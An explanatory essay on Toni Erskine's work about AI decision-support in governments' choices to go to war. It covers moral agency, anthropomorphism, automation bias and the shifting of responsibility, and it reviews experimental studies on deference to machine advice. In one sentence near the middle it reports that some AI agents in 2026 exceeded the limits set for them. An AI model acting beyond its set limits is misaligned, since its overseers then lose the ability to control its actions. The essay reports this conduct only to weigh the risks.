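# Toni Erskine on misplaced trust, anthropomorphism and deference to AI systems

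## Erskine's account of moral agency and AI in decisions to go to war

Toni Erskine, professor of international politics at the Australian National University, argues that artificial intelligence will soon help governments decide whether to go to war, and that leaders who take its advice may feel less responsible for the decision. She thinks this could happen because people see in these systems a capacity for judgement that the systems only imitate. A machine without judgement cannot take on a duty or deserve blame, so leaders remain responsible even if they think they have handed that responsibility over.

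The argument rests on Erskine's earlier theory of institutional responsibility. In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), she asked who has to act when people demand a response to an international crisis. She argued that the most effective agent is often an institution rather than a person, provided that the institution can deliberate and act, and that its circumstances allow it to do what others ask of it. A state that is sovereign only in name may not meet that last condition. *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?* (Erskine 2004) extended the question to corporations, the United Nations and NATO. A 2010 article addressed blame. A Carnegie Council essay summarises the problem as being that a state can deserve punishment while the citizens who would suffer it do not.

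Erskine added machines as a third candidate for responsibility, after people and institutions. In the abstract of a talk to philosophers at ANU, she tentatively called them "simulated moral agents". She has since replaced "simulated" with "synthetic", which suits her purpose better because she means a hypothetical future machine that could bear duties, not one that only appears able to.

Much of Erskine's work on AI and war comes from a research project she led from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine (2025) lists 22 researchers from fields including law, engineering and sociology. They met at two workshops, in June 2023 and July 2024, which she convened with Steven Miller of Harvard, and they tested their recommendations with senior Australian officials. The group sorted its concerns into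 four categories: the displacement of human judgement and the risk of unintended escalation; automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and neglect evidence against it; systems so opaque that a government could not explain why it went to war; and changes to organisations and chains of command. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes were less pessimistic than Erskine, arguing that in a nuclear crisis AI might help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear.

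Erskine presented her own thesis publicly in the John Gee Memorial Lecture on 28 November 2023. According to ANU's announcement of the lecture, *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2023), the neglected danger of existing systems is that they change how citizens, soldiers and states deliberate and how they understand their own responsibility. Two articles followed in 2024, one on the theory of moral agency and one, under the lecture's title, on the decision to wage war. In 2025 Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis extended the worry to the state's ability, as an organisation, to learn from its past conduct. Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, "war"* (2026) introduced a second collection of papers from the project.

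### The war-room and the battlefield

Most debate about military AI concerns how states fight, for example with weapons that select their own targets or software that recommends targets to officers, which Israel has used in Gaza. Erskine and Miller want more attention on the earlier decision to fight at all, which they call the resort to force. They describe this change of focus as "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

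The just war tradition, a centuries-old and still disputed body of principles, makes the same distinction. Its rules for conduct in war (*jus in bello*) require soldiers, for instance, to spare civilians. Its rules for resorting to force (*jus ad bellum*) apply mainly to states. A state needs a just cause, chiefly defence against aggression, though many now also accept protecting people elsewhere from mass atrocities. War must be the last resort, the harm it causes must not outweigh the good it aims at, and it must have a reasonable chance of success. The UN Charter makes part of this law by prohibiting force against other states, with an explicit exception for self-defence against armed attack. Erskine calls such shared ethical and legal expectations norms of restraint.

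A government might want a machine's help in judging these conditions because nearly all of them depend on forecasts of whether a neighbour is about to attack, whether sanctions would work if they had longer, or how many people would die in a war and how many if nobody intervened. Erskine accepts that software that finds patterns in large amounts of data could improve these forecasts.

AI could enter the decision to go to war in two ways. The first is automated self-defence, in which a government lets a machine start hostilities in defined circumstances. A program might retaliate on its own against a cyber-attack, or the uncrewed submarines of two rivals might react to each other until the exchange amounted to war. The second is decision support, in which a system gives predictions, diagnoses or recommendations to the people who make the final decision.

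Erskine's worry about deference, which means adopting a system's output in place of one's own judgement, mainly concerns decision-support systems. When a machine acts alone, nobody is there to defer to it at the moment of decision, because somebody delegated the decision to it earlier. Erskine and Miller use "defer" and "delegate" in this way.

The difference between delegation and deference matters in nuclear policy. Several nuclear states have promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. That promise rules out delegation but does little to prevent deference, because a president who approves a recommendation that nobody in the room can check is still formally in control.

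Outside the nuclear field, governments have said little about AI in decisions to go to war. A declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 covered weapons and the law on the conduct of war. The non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in September 2024 went a little further by mentioning the UN Charter and the risk that AI lowers the threshold of conflict. Erskine and Miller think the gap exists partly because software that helps ministers assess a threat does not look like a weapon, and partly because governments discuss war in secret.

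### Who can bear a duty

A moral agent, in Erskine's sense, is an entity that can have duties and deserve blame. Even a tyrant is a moral agent, which is why it makes sense to condemn him. Such an entity must be able to deliberate, to understand and reflect on its actions and their probable consequences, to evaluate its reasons, and to act on its conclusions. Blame in a particular case also depends on the circumstances. A soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian is still a moral agent, but others may excuse her.

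Most adults meet these conditions, but Erskine stresses that they do so imperfectly. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she points out that human beings reason badly, know little and depend heavily on one another, yet nobody concludes that adults have no duties. The threshold must therefore be modest. Very young children are human but fall below it, so being human is not enough to make something a moral agent. Erskine also thinks being human is not required, and she draws on her earlier work on organisations to support this.

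An organisation counts as an institutional moral agent, on her account, if it has

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a course that some or all members do not favour, and that lets the group examine its reasons;
- mechanisms that turn its decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

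A cabinet vote can illustrate the second condition. Suppose three ministers are deciding whether to intervene, and their rules require a separate vote on each of two tests, just cause and last resort. The first minister sees a just cause but thinks diplomacy could still work. The second has given up on diplomacy but sees no just cause. The third thinks both tests are met. Each test passes by two votes to one, so under its rules the cabinet must go to war, although only one member would have chosen to. The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whose work Erskine draws, made puzzles of this kind well known. They give a fairly precise meaning to the claim that a decision can belong to a body and not just to the people in it.

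Most states pass Erskine's test, as do many corporations and charities. Failed states do not, and neither do the G7 or an ad hoc "coalition of the willing", which have no formal structure for deciding and acting as a group. In those cases responsibility lies with the governments and individuals involved. A state's guilt also does not excuse its leaders, who are still responsible for their own part in its actions.

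States have no feelings or consciousness, so if they are moral agents, consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. Erskine accepts that a machine's lack of an inner life is therefore no argument against its having duties. In her view, sentience determines whether an entity is what philosophers call a moral patient, meaning that others owe it something for its own sake. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, while a baby is only a patient and a state is only an agent.

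The step from states to machines is open to objection. A state deliberates through conscious people, so its example may show only that an agent needs no consciousness beyond that of its members. It does not obviously show that there could be moral agency where nobody is conscious. Erskine grants that institutions are partly made up of human beings, but she treats this as a difference in composition that does not affect what qualifies as a moral agent. She also acknowledges that many scholars of international relations have never accepted that states are moral agents. Neither doubt is a reason to count present AI systems as moral agents. If moral agency also requires consciousness, that is another test which, on Erskine's view, they fail. The objection matters for whether a future machine could be a "synthetic" moral agent.

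In Erskine's account, the obstacle to machines being moral agents is autonomy, a word she complains military usage has weakened. Her example is the Phalanx, a naval defence system that uses radar and a computer to search for a target, track it, fire and check whether it has been destroyed, all without a human operator. People call the Phalanx autonomous, but Erskine says it is so only "in a very weak sense", because it merely reacts, pursuing an aim that engineers gave it and that it cannot evaluate. A machine with what she calls reflexive autonomy could examine and revise its built-in instructions, genuinely choose to do otherwise, and act on its own reasons.

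Erskine and Davis argue that machine learning does not close the gap. A system that learns from data changes its later predictions through mathematical operations on that data, and they do not think this amounts to looking back critically at one's conduct and resolving to change it. Erskine leaves open whether any machine could ever do so, but she is firm that none does now. She bases this on her view of how the systems work and does not offer a test by which an observer could tell real reflection from a good imitation, an omission that matters more as the imitations improve.

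### How close AI advice on war is

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller described the influence of AI on decisions to start wars as "limited and indirect", but predicted that more direct influence was inevitable and probably near. By January 2026 they were calling it "imminent and inevitable". They gave three main reasons in 2024: people already rely on AI for serious decisions in courts, hospitals and aviation; AI seems well suited to forecasting threats; and no state wants to be without a tool its rivals have. In the later article they added a commercial reason. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to supply their models for American defence and national security work. Some of these agreements included explicit promises of help with strategic planning and high-level decisions.

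Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, says its models anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, though this is the company's account of its own product. An American special forces unit, working with Silicon Valley contractors, built a system called Raven Sentry that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy. That system was used in a war that had been going on for years, but a government would plainly want a forecast of an attack before claiming self-defence too.

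All this shows that governments have the means and the motive to take an AI system's advice on whether to start a war, but not that any government has done so. Erskine and Miller concede that their proposal "remains speculative", which is in tension with the word "inevitable". Such deliberations are secret, so the prediction is hard for outsiders to check.

Two reports on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 describe how AI was used in targeting, not in the decision to go to war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that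 Maven enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours and that the programme was using xAI's model Grok.

The public record suggests that people made the decision to attack Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes warnings to the president from the intelligence services and senior officials. AI may have helped produce some of the intelligence, which would be the indirect influence that Erskine and Miller already took for granted in 2024. Nothing in these accounts shows that a decision-support system advised on whether to go to war.

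Battlefield systems might still affect that choice indirectly. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, a targeting tool can distort a government's view of its chances before a war starts, and a reasonable chance of success is one of the conditions for starting one.

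## Why people mistake AI for something human, and what that does to trust

One reason leaders might overrate a machine's advice on war is that the newest systems write like people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now imitate human expression well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Erskine and Miller think that users draw the wrong conclusion from this. Their argument has five steps:

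1. Language models produce text that reads like the work of someone who deliberates, exercises judgement and reflects on their own answers.
2. The models have none of these capacities.
3. Users tend to think that they do.
4. Users therefore overlook the models' limits and have false confidence in their output.
5. People already tend to defer to computers, and false confidence makes them defer more.

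A minister who mistakes an AI forecast for a reasoned and perhaps even ethical judgement will adopt it more readily than one who sees it as a statistical estimate. Erskine and Miller object to assuming that AI's calculating power comes with human capacities, though they do not deny that AI can out-calculate people.

### Whether language models aim at the truth

The second premise relies on the fact that a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next in a series. Erskine and Miller conclude that a model that outputs a falsehood has not made a mistake, because it has done what its designers built it to do. They argue that the models "always make things up", rather than only sometimes, as people often say, and that the result occasionally happens to match reality.

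That is a reasonable account of the first stage of training, but it leaves out what developers now do afterwards. They train models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as calculations or programs that have to pass a test. This training rewards attempts that reach the right answer, so it pushes the model towards output that is correct and not only likely-sounding. In 2026 AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed the reasoning step by step, so luck is a poor explanation. The models still produce one symbol at a time, but we can't judge their reliability from that any more than we can judge a calculator's from the movement of its electrons.

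This criticism only partly carries over to decisions about war, because training of this kind needs answers that can be checked. If a model predicts that a neighbour will attack by June, anyone can check the prediction in June. But once a war has started, nobody can find out whether another six months of sanctions would have worked, and the condition that war be a last resort depends on such claims. Skill learned on checkable problems may carry over to these questions, but it is hard to know whether it has. A leader who has good reason to believe a system's checked proof therefore has much less reason to believe its uncheckable judgements, even when they are written just as fluently. This worry is narrower than the claim that AI systems "always make things up", and easier to defend.

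Scientists also disagree about whether the models have any mental capacities. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a 2026 article, treats whether people are right to attribute mental states to AI as one of the main unsolved problems in cognitive science. Erskine and Miller simply assert that people are wrong to do so.

Erskine could reach her conclusion that responsibility stays with leaders from the weaker premise that a system can be competent without being a moral agent or being accountable. A system might forecast better than every intelligence service and still owe nothing to the people who died because a government followed its advice. Nobody could sensibly blame it or put it on trial.

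The claim about false confidence needs more support, because confidence is false only when a system is worse than its user believes. If AI were better at forecasting than ministers and their staff, deferring to its forecasts could be sensible, and the complaint would have to be about something else, such as a government's inability to explain why it went to war. As the models improve, Erskine's case depends less on their errors and more on who is accountable for the decision.

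Erskine and Miller also say the danger is that people will cede decisions to AI, not that AI will escape human control. But in 2026 some AI agents exceeded the limits set for them, which suggests that both dangers are real.

### What people see in the machine

Psychologists have written a good deal about the third premise, which concerns users. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) review the research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human capacities or feelings to things that lack them. They describe it as largely involuntary. According to an influential theory by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, people know more about human beings than about anything else, so they use that knowledge first when something unfamiliar seems to act. They do this more when they badly want to explain or predict what the thing will do, and when they are lonely.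 Chatbots encourage this habit because their training text is full of people describing their own feelings and experiences, so humanlike traits appear in the output even if no designer put them there.

Johnson (2023) writes in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* that the theory suggests soldiers will be especially prone to anthropomorphism, because they depend on their team for survival and have strong reasons to understand machines whose workings are obscure. His subject is the battlefield, and he admits that much of the discussion is speculative, since few unclassified military studies exist. A cabinet in a crisis would have the same need to understand an opaque system, but presumably less need for companionship from it.

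Surveys give a mixed picture of what users believe. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it conscious. Yet when an open question asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than one person in 200 mentioned consciousness. People mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. The questionnaire may have prompted a belief in the chatbot's consciousness that few participants already held.

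In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate how conscious ChatGPT is on a scale from 1 to 100. About 43 per cent chose the lowest possible score, and the median was 6. The same people gave intellectual capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory an average score of 59, compared with 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear.

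People can also treat a machine as though it had a mind without believing that it has one. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 article, cites a review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. It is therefore too simple to say that users think these systems have minds. A defence minister might sincerely agree that software cannot deliberate and still treat its recommendation as the product of deliberation. If so, a briefing on how language models work would do little to solve the problem.

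Erskine's own illustration involves a much simpler machine, a robot that an engineer had built to clear landmines by treading on them. It was about as long as a small adult, with many legs, and looked like a stick insect. In a test before a military audience, it lost a leg each time it set off a mine, then righted itself and continued on the remaining legs. By the end it was dragging itself forward on a single leg. The engineer considered the test a triumph, but the colonel in charge could not bear it and ordered a halt, complaining that the test was inhumane.

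Erskine does not think the colonel's reaction was all bad, since getting used to mistreating things that seem to suffer may harm the people who do it. But she is troubled by how little it took to provoke that reaction. She asks whether people who can mistake a fairly crude machine for a creature in pain might be just as quick to see a moral agent where there is none.

The inference is weaker than it looks by the standards of Erskine's own theory. The colonel took the robot for a moral patient, not a moral agent. Nothing in the story suggests that he credited it with judgement or would have asked it where to send his troops. The anecdote shows that people readily attribute feelings to machines, but her argument about war depends on people attributing wisdom to them.

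### Expecting future machines to share human restraint

The colonel was wrong about a real machine, but Erskine also warns against a mistake about machines that do not exist and may never exist. If engineers one day built a synthetic moral agent, people might assume that it would resemble them and observe the same limits in war.

Erskine thinks this would be reckless, because such a machine would lack much of what restrains people. A duty to limit suffering makes sense to people partly because they know what pain is. Some soldiers feel sympathy for the enemy. Most care what others think of them, so shared norms can restrain them, and they hope that an enemy they spare will spare them in turn. That hope would mean little to a machine that cannot be hurt. She grants that a machine without hatred might not be tempted to commit atrocities, but it would also lack the sympathy that can stop people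 from committing them.

She also sees a contradiction in plans for fully autonomous weapons that are certain to behave ethically. A machine that can make its own choices can choose to break the rules. Engineers can guarantee its obedience only by removing the autonomy that would make it a moral agent.

All this is speculative, as Erskine says, and it assumes that a machine agent would stand outside human social life. Language models give some reason to doubt that, because they learn from human writing, including centuries of argument about when killing is wrong, and a moral agent developed from them might retain some of that moral thinking. States are also an awkward case for her, because she holds them to duties of restraint even though they feel no pain. She could reply that a state contains people who feel pain and sympathy, but that would strengthen the doubt about whether states are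 a good precedent for machines.

### Relying on a tool and trusting an agent

Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance. Much of the modern discussion starts from Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). She observed that people who trust can be betrayed, not just disappointed as they can be when they only rely on something. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them.

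In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) describes two common accounts of trust. On the first, someone who trusts you is confident of your goodwill as well as your competence, and expects you to be moved by their counting on you. On the second, it makes sense to trust only someone who would deserve blame for letting you down. Placani argues that present AI fits neither account, because it has no goodwill and cannot deserve blame. People who imagine that it has empathy or moral agency may wrongly conclude that it is trustworthy. They may then neglect to ask whether its makers, or the government that is supposed to regulate them, are trustworthy.

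The distinction between relying on a decision-support system and trusting it affects how a government uses one. An official who relies on a forecasting program as she would on a barometer wants to know how often it has been right, and in what conditions. An official who trusts it as she would a good colleague may also expect it to tell her when the question is badly put or the evidence looks thin. If it gives no warning, she may be mildly reassured, even though its silence may mean nothing. Erskine and Miller's worry that users expect careful reflection, and are unprepared when it is missing, applies to the second official.

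Where they set out the argument about the illusion of human-like AI, they use the word "trust" only in defining automation bias, and otherwise write of deference and false confidence. The programme for a June 2026 roundtable from Erskine and Miller's project does list trust and responsibility as themes. "Misplaced trust" is a fair summary of what concerns Erskine, but her technical term is "misplaced responsibility". It covers both errors she identifies: assigning duties or blame to a thing that cannot bear them, and expecting the wrong things of an agent that can.

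Baier's point about betrayal also suggests that people might trust a machine less if it seems more like an agent. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theoretical model along these lines from the *Academy of Management Review*. People dislike betrayal more than ordinary failure, and only something that appears to choose can appear to betray them. A human name and voice may make a system look capable and kind, but they also make the prospect of being let down seem worse. The model does not establish which effect is larger.

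### Whether human-likeness raises trust

Placani cites older experiments in which people put more trust in self-driving cars and virtual assistants that had human characteristics. In recent work with chatbots, the link between human characteristics and trust looks weaker, at least where those characteristics are mostly stylistic.

The largest test is a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries. Some participants talked to a chatbot with a robot emoji and a flat, factual manner. For others, the chatbot had a name and a human emoji, used slang, varied its reply times, showed warmth and asked friendly questions. The human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Participants then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives. The two groups entrusted practically the same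 amount. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a gap as large as 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. People did send the human-like chatbot more messages, so the design changed their behaviour in other ways.

The average results may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one of the human-like conditions. These results are tentative because each condition had about 100 people per country. Casual conversation about food is also very different from advice on war, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold when the stakes are high. All four did the work at Google Research, whose parent company makes chatbots and has an interest in the findings.

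Their explanation for the lack of an effect is that the human touches did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, tested competence directly. They recruited 115 people, mostly young adults, and instructed a chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence to about half of them. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Raising competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed, but increased trust by 2.3 points (0.72 standard deviations), compared with 0.6 points for warmth. The remaining participants used chatbots with different levels of empathy. Their trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot seemed to understand their feelings, but did not rise when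 it seemed to share them.

These ratings measure the trust people report, which can differ from how they act. Colombatto and colleagues also had their 410 participants guess which of two countries had the larger population, then offered them a second opinion that supposedly came from ChatGPT but was actually drawn from earlier participants' answers. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, and people who credited it with more feelings took it somewhat less often. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to follow the advice. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

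This weakens Erskine's use of the colonel as an example, since he saw feelings in the robot. It is more favourable to her argument with Miller, which is about reasoning and judgement. Believing that the machine is clever seems to be what matters, and a plain grey interface with a good record could encourage that belief as much as a chatty one. Removing names and faces might not help much. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight designs for a chatbot that gave investment advice, ranging from "bot#15789" with a picture of a computer to "David" with a photograph of a man. The choice of design explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed.

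The study closest to war simulated drone strikes, though it concerns the battlefield and not the decision to start a war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but they did not know its opinions were random.

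In the first experiment, 135 people worked either with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or with a projection of one. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and its physical presence made no difference. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how human the robot was. Participants changed their minds in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 69 per cent with a machine that had the same speech but no human form. They did so in 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Human-like conversation added a few points at most to an already strong tendency. In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely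 to change their minds.

The participants were students and online volunteers, not officers, and they could not learn during the task that the robot's advice was random. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 per cent, and those who were more confident changed their answers less often. Changing an uncertain answer when an apparently capable partner disagrees is not foolish in itself. Holbrook and colleagues had no condition in which a human partner gave the same random advice, so their results cannot show whether people deferred because the adviser was a machine or would have deferred to any second opinion.

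## Deference to AI recommendations and the shifting of responsibility

Erskine suspects that people who change their answer because a machine disagrees often do not feel fully responsible for what they do next. Her argument combines automation bias with a warning from the engineer Mary Cummings that computers could weaken their users' sense of responsibility.

### Automation bias and the moral buffer

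Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong instruction, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist directed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist did the same.

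Jovchevski and colleagues consider people negligent if they never look at the contrary evidence, and deferential if they look at it and follow the machine anyway. In one study they cite, 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. This improved accuracy in 29 of those cases but replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

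Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, worried about the user's conscience as well as such errors. She argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves psychologically from the harm they do. One of her examples was APACHE, a program that estimates when further treatment of a hospital patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, but an overworked doctor might come to think that the computer had decided to switch off life support.

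Cummings also noted that people tend to see a system as an independent agent when it does a lot by itself and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" Erskine builds on this, arguing that if a machine looks like an agent, its users can come to see it as deciding in their place and so feel less responsible for decisions that are still theirs.

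Erskine thinks that people accept a machine's output too readily and feel less responsible for the result, but she denies that they actually are less responsible.

People can also accept a machine's advice when they doubt its reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable. They preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

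There is more evidence that people accept what machines tell them than that machines make people feel less responsible. Cummings relies mainly on examples and analogies, along with interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. She also describes a flight simulation experiment in which people made fewer automation errors if they had to justify their performance. Feeling responsible probably makes people check more, which fits Erskine's worry but does not show that using a machine makes them feel less responsible.

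### Two ways to shed responsibility

In her 2024 article on moral agency, Erskine describes two ways people unburden themselves, one of which is to pass responsibility to something that cannot bear it. She compares this to blaming the "international community" when nobody stops an atrocity. No single body of that name can decide or act, so the governments that could have acted escape attention. A leader who says the algorithm chose war shifts responsibility in the same way.

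The other error is for a leader to accept some responsibility but believe that the machine bears the rest. Erskine cites the political scientist Michael Barnett, who complained of "democratizing blame", in which guilty parties point to so many others that their own share seems negligible. The error is worse with a machine because nobody takes on the share that the leader gives away.

Erskine argues that an agent's responsibility need not shrink when other real agents share it. If several governments deliberately wage a war that none could wage alone, each is responsible for it. Some will disagree, since a state that lent an airfield seems less responsible than the state that planned the invasion. But her conclusion about machines does not depend on this claim, because a machine cannot bear any responsibility.

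Erskine also says that we should expect more of people who use AI, because it extends their ability to foresee and act. This argument is persuasive if a system shows a minister evidence she would otherwise have missed. But a system that gives only a recommendation gives her more to act on without helping her judge whether the recommendation is sound.

### How approval becomes a formality

Erskine's main example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret for use in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can find, track and shoot a target without human help, but the current version requires an operator's approval:

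1. The turret detects someone and identifies a potential target.
2. A loudspeaker broadcasts a warning in Korean: "Turn back. Turn back, or we'll shoot!"
3. An operator at a nearby computer enters a password, which unlocks the gun.
4. The operator gives a further command by hand, and the gun fires.

A human operator formally decides whether to shoot, but only after the machine has identified someone as a target. If she tends to trust the machine, she may no longer ask whether this person is an enemy, only whether there is a reason not to shoot. If she can't think of one, she types the password. She has chosen to shoot, but may feel that she was carrying out an instruction. Erskine presents this as a risk and gives no evidence that the gun's operators behave this way.

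Erskine approves of the "we" in the warning because it reminds the operator of her own part. The word could also have the opposite effect by suggesting that the operator and the gun are partners who share the decision.

Approval can become a formality for more ordinary reasons. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss press reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza, while superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. They add that someone who overrides a system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, but someone who accepts its advice can blame the AI.

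The facts about Lavender are in dispute. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Even if the reports are right, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the problem misuse of the system rather than "automation bias", because operators had no time to check its recommendations. In that case, a reminder on the screen would do little good, because the operators would need more time and different orders.

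### What soldiers do with machine advice

The largest recent experiment on soldiers found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on machines.

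*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. The comparison also doesn't show how often soldiers would approve a wrong target from either source. If the press reports about Gaza are right, real operators are under pressure to approve strikes, and that pressure is hard to recreate in an experiment.

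In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each image. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

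In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. When the analysis included only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers.

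The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the study cannot show that their training was the cause.

The same study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are doubtful because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, and the paper reports 516. The AI was right in only about half of them, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count likely includes rounds in which a cadet had already given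 the right answer and had nothing to change. The result is therefore weak evidence that soldiers reject good advice.

The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. If ministers follow the same pattern, one who has had a couple of briefings on AI may be easier to sway than one who has had none. The figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

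Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to work that out during combat, and believed that the climbing airliner was descending towards them. If she is right, the crew misread the system more than they distrusted it.

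### When the machine is the better judge

It seems unfair to call deference a bias when the machine is more accurate than the user. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is much more accurate than people and users have no practical way to check it. They object to deference when the user has seen evidence that the system is wrong in the case at hand.

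Users may also defer to an AI because of its reputation rather than its track record. In another experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice that the researchers labelled as coming from an AI favoured cooperation. Advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

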